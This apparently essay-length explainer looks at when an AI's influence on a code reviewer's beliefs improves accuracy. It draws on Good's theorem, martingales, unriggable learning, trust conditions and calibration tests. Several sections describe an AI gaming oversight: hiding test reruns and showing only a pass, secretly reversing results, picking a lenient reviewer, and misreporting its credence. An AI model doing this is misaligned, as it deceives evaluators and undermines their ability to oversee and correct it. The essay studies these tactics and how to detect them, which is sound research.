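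This argument doesn't require the AI's probabilities to be perfect. In the example where the AI's credence is 0.95 and it moves the evaluator from 0.60 to 0.90, the move improves accuracy on average as long as more than 75 percent of such claims are true. The AI could therefore be overconfident by nearly 20 percentage points and still help. This margin shrinks as the AI moves the evaluator further, because the threshold rises with the evaluator's final credence.

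How much weight the AI's credence deserves depends largely on why the AI and the evaluator disagree. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) presents a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann about people who start with the same prior probabilities and then receive different information. If their resulting credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then those credences must be equal. If the AI and the evaluator share a prior, and the AI is at 0.95 because it has seen more, the evaluator has good reason to treat the AI's credence as evidence, and an open exchange should end the disagreement. The theorem by Kartik and colleagues applies most directly when the two began with different priors. In that case, the AI's 0.95 may reflect only an optimistic prior, perhaps one that training gave it. In practice it will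 often be hard to tell which case applies, and the AI's own account of why it disagrees is open to the same doubts as its credence.

Even with shared priors, learning the AI's credence is a poor substitute for learning its evidence. In an example adapted from Liang, a program works only if two switches are in the same position, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The AI sees one switch and the evaluator sees the other. Both think the program has a one-half probability of working, and telling each other so doesn't change either probability. But if the AI says which way its switch points, the evaluator knows whether the program works.

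## What happens if the evaluator's own beliefs are used?

An evaluator with a credence of 0.60 who judges influence by that credence seems unable to approve of any, since under a strictly proper scoring rule they expect every fixed move away from 0.60 to reduce their accuracy. Asking them after the explanation has raised their credence to 0.90 doesn't help, because they would then approve of the move to 0.90, just as they would have approved of a move to 0.30 if the AI had talked them down to that instead.

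Asking the evaluator to assess a policy of listening, before they know what they will hear, avoids this problem. Suppose the AI will run a test of the code that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and will show the result whatever it is. The evaluator, who gives the code a 0.6 probability of being correct, expects a pass with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. A pass would raise their probability that the code is correct to 0.48/0.56 = 0.857, and a fail would lower it to 0.12/0.44 = 0.273. Their expected Brier penalty is 0.24 now. It would be 0.122 after a pass and 0.198 after a fail, for a weighted average of 0.156, so they expect to gain about 0.084 from seeing the result.

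The evaluator expects to become more accurate because a pass is more likely when the code is sound, so they tend to raise their probability that the code is sound when it really is.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you want to bet on a horse. You can estimate its chances from the identity of the jockey alone, or from everything you know. Under the theory of probability Ayer was criticizing, each estimate is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is unclear why you should prefer the second.

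Good's answer was that you can expect more evidence to improve your decisions. In his set-up, you have to choose one of several acts and can make a free observation first. If you do, you will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Good proved that, by your own probabilities, the expected utility of looking first is never lower than that of choosing straight away.

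If you look at the observation before choosing, you can pick the best act for each possible result instead of a single act for all of them. This can't be worse on average, because you could ignore the result and do what you would have done anyway. It is strictly better unless one act is best whatever the result.

For example, suppose merging a sound code change is worth 1, merging a flawed one is worth −3, and not merging is worth 0. An evaluator who gives the change a 0.60 probability of being sound expects −0.60 from merging, so they don't merge. With the 80 percent accurate test, they would merge only after a pass, and before seeing the result they would expect 0.48 × 1 − 0.08 × 3 = 0.24. If merging a flawed change were worth −9, they wouldn't merge even after a pass, so the test would be worth nothing to them.

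Others found this before Good. Torsell describes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson with closely related arguments, and a proof by L. J. Savage from 1954.

### The version for accuracy

We can apply Good's theorem to accuracy by treating the choice of a credence as an act and the Brier penalty as its loss. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved the stronger result that, under certain conditions, conditionalisation is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. Conditionalisation means setting your new credence in a claim equal to your old credence in it given the evidence, which is what Bayes' rule calculates. Epistemic utility is a measure of how good your beliefs are as beliefs.

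The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* starts from strict propriety. In our example, someone who has seen a pass and has a credence of 0.857 expects that number to score better than any other. Someone who has seen a fail expects the same of 0.273. So an evaluator who has to write down their future credences in advance should write 0.857 for a pass and 0.273 for a fail. The table compares this plan with others, using the evaluator's initial probabilities.

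| Plan | Credence after a pass | Credence after a fail | Expected Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the result | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Move halfway to the Bayesian answer | 0.729 | 0.436 | +0.063 |
| Conditionalise | 0.857 | 0.273 | +0.084 |
| Treat the test as infallible | 1 | 0 | +0.040 |
| Believe the AI whatever the test shows | 0.857 | 0.857 | −0.066 |

An evaluator who reacts too weakly to the test still gets three quarters of the benefit, while one who treats it as infallible gets less than half.

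In this example, the other parties also approve of the test. If the code is sound with probability p, the expected gain is about 0.154 − 0.116p, which is positive for every p. The AI at 0.95 expects a gain of 0.044 and the reference forecaster at 0.70 expects 0.073, although they disagreed about the explanation that took the evaluator to 0.90. They only have to agree about the test's reliability. Other parties won't always approve of an honest test, since an AI that is nearly certain of a claim can expect the test to mislead an already confident evaluator. But under any strictly proper rule, the evaluator's own probabilities never lead them to expect that honest evidence will make them less accurate.

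### Predictable changes of mind

The evaluator's two possible credences after the test average to 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.60, which equals their credence before the test. This is the martingale property, and it holds for any evidence on which they plan to conditionalise. If you expect a conversation to leave you more confident on average, either you should be more confident already or you expect something other than evidence to influence you.

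It also limits how often an evaluator should expect to be very confident. An evaluator who assigns a probability of 0.60 can expect to reach 0.90 or more at most two thirds of the time, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.60 even if they fell to zero in every other case. A juror at 0.10 can expect to reach 0.96 at most about 10 percent of the time. In the Old Bailey experiment, the trained prosecutor raised such jurors to 0.96 on average. Honest evidence could have done this only if the juror's 0.10 was far too low for those cases.

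A developer could therefore record evaluators' credences before and after they hear from an AI and look for a drift in the average, but a drift doesn't prove that the AI manipulated anyone. If 90 percent of the code changes are sound and the evaluator starts at 0.60 every time, the honest 80 percent accurate test will raise their average credence to about 0.70. The martingale property holds under the evaluator's own probabilities, so a drift may just mean that those probabilities were wrong.

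### Unriggable learning, and whose prior it uses

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) build a similar condition into the design of an AI. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to score well on it, which gives it a reason to learn whichever function is easiest to satisfy. They call the learning process unriggable if the agent's choice of policy doesn't affect the expected reward function, in which case the expectation forms a martingale.

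In their main example, a child decides between banking and medicine by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Rewards are easier to get in banking. Whether the child can rig the outcome depends on the prior probabilities of the parents' answers.

If the parents are sure to agree but the child doesn't know which career they will name, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable, which is a stronger condition than unriggable. If the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the process is still unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable, because the choice of parent can change the outcome. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the career by choosing whom to ask. All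 three cases use the same rule for learning from an answer and differ only in the prior.

In the model, this prior is the agent's, which knows the relevant probabilities and uses them to choose its policy. This matters when the evaluator's probabilities differ from the agent's. Suppose an AI can choose which of two reviewers will check its code. The developer thinks each has a 60 percent chance of approving it, so under the developer's prior the choice doesn't affect the expected verdict. But if the AI has learned that one reviewer approves everything, it can guarantee approval by choosing that reviewer. The condition removes the AI's incentive to rig its feedback only if it holds under the AI's probabilities. If it holds only under the developer's, the developer doesn't see a way to rig the feedback, but the AI might.

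The agent may also prefer to learn nothing. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world where money was worth 10 under the banker's reward function and a stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor's. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent weighted the two reward functions equally as long as it asked neither parent, so it avoided them and took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own weighting but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

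An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game and whether its goal is for White to win or lose. Without interference, the goal matches the side, so the agent tries to win. But the agent can swap the two goals before the toss, so that its goal is to lose. It does this because losing on purpose is easier than winning, and the process is still unriggable because each goal still has a probability of one half.

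The same can happen to an evaluator. Suppose one starts with a credence of 0.50 and relies on a test that is 80 percent accurate, but the AI secretly reverses each result before showing it. The evaluator then moves to 0.8 when the correct credence is 0.2, and to 0.2 when it is 0.8. Their average credence stays at 0.50, so a check for drift would not detect the reversal, but their expected Brier gain is −0.27 instead of the +0.09 they would get from unaltered results.

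Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual, for example by rewarding the agent according to what someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on. For code review, this would mean using the verdict the evaluator would have reached without the AI's explanation. The AI would gain nothing from persuading the evaluator, but the verdict would also lose the benefit of good explanations.

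### When the AI selects the evidence

The guarantee from Good's theorem fails if the evaluator is wrong about how the AI produced the evidence. Suppose the AI runs the 80 percent accurate test up to ten times, stops at the first pass, and shows only that pass. If it never gets one, it shows nothing. Assume errors in different runs are independent.

If the code is sound, at least one pass in ten runs is almost certain. If it is flawed, the probability of a pass is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893. Such a pass warrants a credence of only 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.893) = 0.627 that the code is sound, but an evaluator who thinks the AI ran the test once will move to 0.857. The expected Brier gain is about −0.05, even though the pass is real and the AI has stated nothing false.

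The next table varies the number of runs. The unaware evaluator treats a pass as the result of a single run and stays at 0.60 when shown nothing. The informed evaluator knows the procedure and also updates when shown nothing.

| Maximum number of runs | Credence warranted by a pass | Expected gain, unaware evaluator | Expected gain, informed evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.857 | +0.037 | +0.084 |
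| 2 | 0.800 | +0.026 | +0.103 |
| 3 | 0.753 | +0.010 | +0.088 |
| 4 | 0.717 | −0.005 | +0.070 |
| 10 | 0.627 | −0.050 | +0.016 |

The informed evaluator benefits in every row, as Good's theorem implies, but with ten runs the benefit is very small. The ten results together are nearly conclusive, and if the AI reported all of them, the expected gain would be about 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.24.

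The unaware evaluator can't detect this with their own probabilities, which give an expected gain of 0.084. The figure of −0.05 combines their credence about the code with accurate information about what the AI does. A developer who wants to use "the evaluator's beliefs" therefore has to decide whether to include their beliefs about the AI.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, discusses the assumption that fails here. Good's proof treats the things you might learn as a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true and you learn that one. But when you learn a fact, you also learn that you have learned it, and this can matter. Schwarz's example is someone who would enjoy a crime novel but first has the chance to read a plot summary, which would spoil the book whoever the villain is. In code review, the evaluator learns that the AI showed them a pass. This is equivalent to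 learning that the test passed if the AI runs one test and always reports it, but not if the AI hides reruns.

### Influence that isn't evidence

An explanation can be evidence, just as a test can. It justifies raising the evaluator's probability that the code is sound from 0.60 to 0.90 only if such a convincing explanation is six times as likely when the code is sound as when it is flawed. Under the Brier rule, the move reduces accuracy on average if the real ratio is below two. If a language model can defend flawed code as convincingly as sound code, the ratio is one, so its explanation should leave the evaluator at 0.60 unless they can check what it says.

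*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's theorem to people who update on uncertain information, such as an evaluator who is only 90 percent sure that the AI ran the test. But no theorem of this kind covers flattery, threats, or an argument so long that the evaluator gives up, because these change a credence without giving the evaluator anything to conditionalise on.

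Real evidence can also mask such an influence. Suppose the AI honestly reports the result of the 80 percent accurate test, but its confident tone adds 0.10 to the probability the evaluator would otherwise have assigned. The evaluator then assigns 0.957 after a pass and 0.373 after a fail. The tone lowers expected accuracy by exactly 0.01, which reduces the gain from 0.084 to 0.074. An evaluator who had to accept or refuse the result and the tone together would still accept them. To detect the tone's effect, the developer would have to compare the AI's report with a plain report of the same test, because a comparison with no report at all would show only the combined effect of the test and the tone.

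### False beliefs about what the AI did

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study evaluators who misunderstand the behaviour they are rating. In an early experiment they mention, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré suggest that a developer who knows what the evaluator believed can apply the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator thought they saw, not to what the robot did. In this case, the developer would conclude that the evaluator likes grasping.

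In their model, behaviour has a list of features, and the evaluator's rating is the sum of the features they think are present, weighted by how much they like each one. In one example, the relevant features of code are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator rates four pieces of code and believes none has a vulnerability, though one does. Their ratings therefore contain no information about how they feel about vulnerabilities, and a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities would fit the feedback perfectly.

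Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator rates it −3 and gives 5 to the code whose vulnerability they missed. Both pieces are valid and have a vulnerability, but none of the other listed features. A developer who looks only at the code sees identical features with different ratings, but one who knows that the evaluator missed one of the vulnerabilities can work out that the evaluator values vulnerabilities at −8.

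This works only if the developer has a good enough model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that the model doesn't have to be exact, and they propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. Their paper is theoretical, and they present this proposal as preliminary. The method keeps the evaluator's values but relies on the developer for the facts about what the AI did. If there were hidden reruns, someone would have to find out about them for the method to work.

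### Should an AI act on human beliefs?

In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski argues that an AI could know exactly what you value and still not be aligned with you, if it pursues your values according to its own beliefs. He proposes a general rule for AI decisions, which is to choose the action that looks best by your values and your probabilities, as far as the AI can estimate them.

Demski's clearest example is a plan that the AI expects to have very good consequences and people expect to have very bad ones, with no time to test who is right. An AI that uses its own beliefs goes ahead with the plan, while one that follows his proposal does not. In our merging example, merging the code has an expected value of 0.80 under the AI's probability of 0.95 and −0.60 under the evaluator's probability of 0.60, so only an AI that uses its own beliefs would merge it.

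Demski argues, in part, that a person's choices don't reveal their beliefs and values separately. Someone who takes few precautions against a problem may think it unlikely or may not care much about it. A 1 percent chance of losing 100 and a 10 percent chance of losing 10 have the same expected loss. So an AI that keeps a person's values but replaces their probabilities has to distinguish the two, and the person's behaviour isn't enough to do that. One commenter replied that the two differ in practice, since probabilities change with new information and idealized values don't.

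The same commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy you the ticket, even if it can't explain how it knows and you would disapprove. Demski answered that this depends on what you think of the AI. If you believe it is well calibrated about lottery tickets, you will like the policy of letting it buy them in such cases, so an AI that acts on your beliefs will buy the ticket. If you believe it is often wrong about them, you have no reason to want it to buy one.

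This is a good reply, and it rests on the same distinction between a policy and a particular move that helped the evaluator at 0.60. But it doesn't address the case where the AI is right and you wrongly distrust it. The commenter would be happy with an AI that had true beliefs and the right values, even if it couldn't justify anything to anyone, whereas Demski wanted people to have good grounds for trusting it. Dorst and colleagues address the further question of what such trust requires with a condition they call total trust.

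The commenter also asked how an AI limited to human beliefs could do better than people. The commenter argued that if the AI explains its plan and you then approve, it has changed your beliefs and is aligned with something it can manipulate. Demski replied only that he would have to think harder about how their framings of the problem differed.

Another exchange in the thread suggests a partial answer. Demski argued that the AI could use its greater computing power to search for plans that are good by your lights and tell you what it finds. A different commenter pointed out that the AI had to judge its actions by your present beliefs, because otherwise it could simply change them. But by those beliefs, the answer it finds may look unlikely to be right, so it seems that the AI shouldn't give it, which is the same apparent dead end as at 0.60. However, you may doubt a particular answer and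 still want the AI to tell you whatever its search finds. If the AI judges that policy by the beliefs you had beforehand, it can't win approval just by changing your mind afterwards, though it can still exploit any mistakes you had already made about how it works.

Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", doubted that his own probabilities were worth preserving, because he was confused about what they should be. Demski agreed that it was unclear whether an AI should hold on to them permanently. In later comments, Demski explained that he meant the beliefs people would endorse on reflection rather than the ones they have now. This makes the proposal more attractive, but nobody can get the relevant number just by asking the evaluator.

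One commenter proposed a compromise: if forced to choose immediately, they would build an AI that pursues human values according to its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what people would approve. Demski did not adopt this, and later quoted it as an example of the resistance to his post. Under this compromise, the AI with credence 0.95 would have to ask before merging the code. But asking also gives it a chance to persuade the evaluator. If it shows them one pass from up to ten hidden runs, the evaluator's credence rises to 0.857, so they expect a value of 0.43 from merging and agree. But the pass warrants a credence of only 0.627, at which the expected value is −0.49.

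## When should an evaluator trust the AI's probabilities?

Judging an AI's influence by the AI's own credences is circular unless the evaluator has grounds, independent of the AI, for relying on them. A record of how the AI's earlier claims turned out might provide such grounds. The evaluator needs to know what they would have to believe about the AI to rely on its credences, and then whether any evidence supports that belief.

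### Trust about a single claim

Suppose an evaluator has a credence of 0.60 that a code change is sound and must decide, before hearing the AI's credence, whether to adopt it. Dorst and colleagues define a condition for this, simple trust. You simply trust an expert about a claim if, for every number t, learning that the expert's credence is at least t would put yours at t or higher, and learning that it is at most t would put yours at t or lower. Levinstein (2023), in *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, defends a related principle about when to defer to objective chances.

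Levinstein also proved that you simply trust an expert about a claim exactly when you expect the expert's credence to be at least as accurate as your own under every strictly proper scoring rule. The rules must also be continuous and give a lower penalty to credences closer to the truth. You expect the two credences to be equally accurate only if you are sure that they are the same.

For example, if the evaluator thinks the AI is equally likely to have a credence of 0.95 or 0.25, simple trust requires the evaluator to believe that at least 95 percent of the changes the AI rates at 0.95 are sound, and at most 25 percent of those it rates at 0.25. If the evaluator thinks the real figures are 85 and 35 percent, the AI is overconfident in both directions and the condition fails. Adopting the AI's credence would still reduce the evaluator's expected Brier penalty, from 0.24 to about 0.19. But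 if the code belongs to a payment system, where merging a sound change is worth 1 and merging a flawed one is worth −9, the AI would merge every change it rates at 0.95, for an average of 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50, which is worse than merging nothing. Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right scoring rule for you depends on the decisions you expect to face. This AI is good enough for someone whose decisions depend only on whether a credence is above or below 0.5.

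An evaluator who knows how the AI errs can also correct for it, by moving to 0.85 when the AI's credence is 0.95 and to 0.35 when it is 0.25. This reduces the expected penalty slightly further, to 0.1775. So an AI's credence can be useful evidence even if nobody should adopt it unchanged. A developer who puts the AI's credence straight into the formula for expected accuracy gain doesn't make this correction, and so needs the stronger condition.

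Simple trust does not require perfect calibration. An example from Dorst and colleagues, applied here to code, has four equally likely cases. The AI is rightly certain that the code is sound in one and that it is flawed in another. In the other two its credence that the code is sound is 0.60, but the code is sound in only one of them. An evaluator who learns that the AI's credence is at least 0.60 should move from 0.50 to two thirds, and one who learns that it is at most 0.60 should move to one third. Both moves satisfy the condition, even though the AI is miscalibrated at 0.60. Adopting the AI's credences would lower the evaluator's expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.13.

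If the evaluator simply trusts the AI, the evaluator's prior probabilities and the AI's probabilities both favour the policy of adopting the AI's credence, so a developer can use either to assess that policy. This agreement doesn't extend to an AI that pushes the evaluator past the AI's own credence.

### Trust for every decision

Most decisions depend on more than one true-or-false claim. Total trust extends the condition to quantities, such as the number of users a bug will affect or the money a change will save. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity and every number t, you would expect the quantity to be at least t after learning that the expert does.

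Dorst and colleagues prove that you have total trust in an expert exactly when, for every possible decision, you prefer to let the expert choose for you using their probabilities and your values. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as yours, on every measure of accuracy by which each person expects their own estimate to do best.

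One half of the proof shows that if total trust fails, there is at least one decision you wouldn't hand over to the AI. Say it fails because, when the AI estimates a payoff at 10 or more, you would estimate it at only 8. Suppose the choice is between that payoff and a fixed 9, and the AI's estimate is never between 9 and 10. If the AI chooses for you, it takes the uncertain payoff in exactly the cases where you think it is worth 8, so you would rather take the 9 every time.

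Trusting an expert about every individual claim is not enough. The next table applies numbers from a counterexample by Dorst and colleagues to a code change.

| What the change does | Payoff from merging | Evaluator's probability | AI's credences in the three outcomes if this one is true | Payoff the AI then expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds the program up | +29 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | +6.9 |
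| Makes no difference | −3 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | +0.3 |
| Breaks something | −13 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | +0.6 |

The evaluator simply trusts the AI about each outcome and every combination of outcomes. But the AI expects a positive payoff from merging in every row, so it is certain to merge, while the evaluator expects merging to lose 0.26. The AI's credences are good guides to each question separately, but they lead to a decision the evaluator would reject.

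Under total trust, you can also defer to experts who doubt themselves. An older principle, Reflection, requires you to adopt an expert's exact probabilities once you learn them. Suppose an AI is only 80 percent sure that its opinions are the ones worth following. If you learn that they are, you should be certain of it, but Reflection would require you to be only 80 percent sure, like the AI. Total trust requires only that your estimates end up on the same side of each threshold as the expert's, so an AI can admit that it may be unreliable and still deserve trust.

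### An expert who is always wrong

An expert nobody should follow can still satisfy some weaker conditions for trust. Dorst and colleagues illustrate this with two possible worlds. In the code setting, the evaluator has a credence of 0.50 that the code is sound. The AI's credence that the code is sound is 0.20 if it is sound and 0.80 if it is flawed. Given an even bet on whether the code is sound, the AI always picks the losing side. Its Brier penalty is 0.64 in both worlds, compared with 0.25 for the evaluator.

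Philosophers who wanted to allow for self-doubting experts proposed a revised principle called New Reflection, under which you adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what its own opinions are. This AI satisfies New Reflection. If it learned that its credence that the code is sound was 0.20, it could work out that the code must be sound, and the evaluator would conclude the same. But the AI fails total trust, because an evaluator who learns that the AI's credence is at least 0.80 should lower their own to zero.

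The evaluator expects to lose 0.39 in accuracy under a policy of adopting this AI's credences, while the AI, when its credence is 0.80, expects to improve the evaluator's accuracy by 0.09.

### When the AI has different values

So far, the AI has chosen on the evaluator's behalf using the evaluator's values. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask what changes if the AI's values may differ from the evaluator's. They distinguish universal delegation, where a person would let an AI make any decision, from delegation of particular kinds of decision.

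If you and the AI share the same values, universal delegation requires total trust. If your values might differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that it requires something close to perfect alignment. Whenever you would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and values, the AI must prefer it too. Otherwise, given a choice between just those two actions, the AI would choose the one you consider worse. An AI that is rewarded for every merge fails this condition even if it knows for certain which code changes are flawed.

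The theorem assumes that both parties maximize expected utility, that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible actions is rich enough. Herrmann and colleagues accept that neural networks rarely fit this description. They argue that universal delegation is demanding even with a transparent, rational agent and will be harder with an opaque one.

Limited delegation can be reasonable under much weaker conditions. In one of their examples, you think rain is 50 percent likely and will have the chance to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price you don't yet know. You think the AI is very underconfident, with a credence in rain of 0.60 whenever it will rain and 0.40 whenever it won't. At prices between 40 and 60 cents, the AI buys the ticket only when it will rain. If the price is 50 cents, for example, you expect to make 25 cents by delegating and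 nothing by choosing for yourself. Below 40 cents the AI always buys, and above 60 cents it never does, which is also what you would do. Delegating is therefore at least as good at every price. But if the ticket costs 90 cents and you learn that the AI's credence is 0.60, you will be certain of rain and want to buy the ticket, while the AI won't.

An AI may also be worth using because it has better options. Herrmann and colleagues compare Alice, who can choose among three kinds of gamble, with Bob, who has the same beliefs and values but can also choose from two more kinds that never lose money. They score each by average losses from wrong choices minus average gains from right ones, so lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, and she would gain from hiring him even if he charged a modest fee. But an AI's extra options can include sophisticated manipulation, one of their examples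 of what an AI can do and people can't. An evaluator should not count manipulation in the AI's favour.

The accuracy test requires less than any of this, since it uses only the AI's credence in one claim. But the AI's values still matter if the developer has to ask the AI for that credence, because an AI that wants the merge may misreport its credence.

### What a track record can show

The obvious evidence for trusting an AI's probabilities is its record of past claims, which can show whether it is well calibrated. But a well-calibrated AI can still be uninformative. If 60 percent of all changes are sound, an AI that assigns each change a 0.60 probability of being sound is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the evaluator distinguish sound changes from unsound ones.

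An AI can have a good overall record and still do badly in the cases where it has influence. Suppose it gave each of 100 changes a 0.90 probability of being sound, and 90 were sound. For 80 of these changes, the evaluator had independently reached 0.90, and 78 were sound. For the other 20, the evaluator had reached only 0.60, and 12 were sound. The evaluator's figure was exactly right for the 20 changes on which the two disagreed, so moving from 0.60 to 0.90 had an average accuracy gain of −0.09. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) studies a test that would reveal this problem, because it checks whether each expert is calibrated conditional on what the other experts predicted. The paper shows that an expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others do.

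An AI that is well calibrated on claims people have checked may be poorly calibrated on claims they haven't. Suppose an AI assigns 0.95 to a set of claims, and 95 percent of the checked ones are true but only 70 percent of the unchecked ones are. Moving an evaluator from 0.60 to 0.95 then raises accuracy by an average of 0.12 on the checked claims and lowers it by 0.05 on the unchecked ones. The AI's track record includes only the checked claims, so it shows only the gain.

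There are good reasons to expect an AI's calibration to differ between the claims people check and the claims an evaluator relies on it for. People tend to check claims that are easy to check, while an evaluator relies on the AI most when the question is hard. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that language models were overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A developer who looked only at easy questions might conclude that a model was underconfident and raise its credences, which would make it more overconfident on hard questions. An AI might also take more care over claims it expects someone to verify.

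Choosing at random which claims to investigate deals with both problems, as long as someone could settle any of the claims with enough effort. It doesn't help with claims that nobody can settle in time, such as whether a flaw will surface in ten years. The evaluator has to assume that the AI is as reliable on these as it was on the claims that were settled, and the record can't justify that assumption.

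### How an uninformed forecaster can pass

Even with unlimited data, testing a single forecaster may not reveal whether they know anything about the events they forecast. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers a forecaster who announces probabilities for one event after another, and a tester who uses the forecasts and outcomes to decide whether to reject the forecaster. Sandroni proved that if the test passes anyone who announces the true probabilities, whatever process generates the events, then someone who knows nothing about the process can also pass, whatever the outcomes.

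The proof sets up a game between the forecaster and Nature, which picks the process. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, even one that picks at random among many processes, they could calculate the correct probabilities and pass the test by announcing them. A minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster has a single randomized strategy that works against all of Nature's strategies, without knowing which one Nature is using.

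A forecaster who has never looked at any code can still build a record that passes a calibration test, roughly as follows. Suppose the changes rated at 0.6 have been sound more than 60% of the time, and those rated at 0.7 less than 70% of the time. The forecaster can choose at random between 0.6 and 0.7 for the next change, with the odds set so that the errors tend to shrink whether or not that change is sound. Shmaya extended the result to every Borel test, a mathematical class that covers practically any rule a tester could write down.

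A tester could instead require a low average Brier penalty. But if the outcomes were really as unpredictable as coin tosses, an expert who knew this would say 0.5 each time, score 0.25 and fail. The requirement makes sense only if the tester thinks the events are more predictable than that. Stewart shows more generally that when a tester has prior beliefs about the process, effective tests usually exist if the tester accepts a small probability, calculated from those beliefs, of failing a true expert. That risk is reasonable to accept, but it means that the evidence for trusting the AI's probabilities depends on the tester's own probabilities.

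An evaluator could also ask for more than one forecast per event. Olszewski and Sandroni note in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) that some tests can't be passed by an uninformed forecaster, but only if they use what the forecaster would have predicted after data that never occurred. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), they constructed a test that an uninformed forecaster can't reliably pass and that is unlikely to reject a correct one. A human expert would have to write down a huge number of hypothetical forecasts. A developer could instead run copies of a language model on altered histories, which makes the idea more feasible, though it would still take a lot of computation.

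### Comparing two forecasters

The obstacle disappears if there are two forecasters and one of them is informed. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple reputation-based test can identify the informed one to any desired degree of precision within a fixed finite time. The tester needs neither prior knowledge of the true probabilities nor hypothetical forecasts. In Sandroni's game, Nature gains nothing by choosing a process at random, because a random choice among processes is just another process. But if a rival knows which process Nature chose, an ignorant forecaster can no longer pass merely by matching the average.

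A running comparison of likelihoods shows why such tests work. The tester starts with a ratio of 1 and, after each outcome, multiplies it by the first forecaster's probability for what happened divided by the second's. Suppose an AI gives half of a team's code changes a 0.90 probability of being sound and the other half 0.30, and these are the true probabilities, while its rival gives every change 0.60. If a change that the AI put at 0.90 is sound, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.5, and if it is flawed, the ratio falls by a factor of 4. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows by about 0.205 per change, so the AI can expect to be ahead by 20 to 1 after about 15 changes. The probability that the rival ever gets ahead of a correctly informed AI by 20 to 1 is at most 5 percent, however the rival chooses its forecasts.

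This is encouraging for a developer with several models, but a model can win the comparison just because its rival is poor, and there may be a winner even if neither model is informed. Two models trained on similar data can also share a mistake, in which case their forecasts barely differ and the ratio hardly changes. Like the tests of a single forecaster, the comparison needs verified outcomes.

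### Checks that need no ground truth

A developer can detect some errors without knowing the truth, because probabilities have to be consistent with each other. An AI's credence that the code has a serious flaw and its credence that it doesn't should add up to 1. Its credence that two components both work should not exceed its credence that the first one does. If its credence that a component works is 0.95 for each of three components, its credence that all three work should be between 0.85 and 0.95. And if it gives a 0.95 probability that code it wrote works, but 0.75 for the same code with another author's name on it, and has no reason to think the name matters, at least one of those numbers is wrong.

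An inconsistency in the AI's credences makes them less accurate than they could be. Suppose the AI gives 0.90 to "the code has no serious flaw" and 0.30 to "the code has a serious flaw". These add up to 1.2 instead of 1. If the code is sound, the two Brier penalties total 0.10, and if it is flawed, they total 1.30. Lowering both credences by 0.10 changes the totals to 0.08 and 1.28. The correction reduces the total penalty by 0.02 either way, so the AI, the evaluator and anyone else should approve of it, whatever they think of the code.

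Failing these checks is much stronger evidence against an AI's credences than passing them is in their favor. An AI with credences of 0.95 and 0.05 is consistent even if it is wrong about the code, and the AI in the two-world example is consistent even though it always favors the wrong answer. Training a model to pass could also make its errors consistent with one another without making them smaller. The checks are most useful for ruling out an AI's credences on questions with no record.

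### How well calibrated are current models?

Recent measurements don't support adopting language models' stated probabilities without correction. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence in their answers to 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier rule. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence. Larger models and those given more reasoning effort generally did better, but newer models didn't always do better than older ones, so a developer can't assume that an upgraded model will do as well as the one it replaces.

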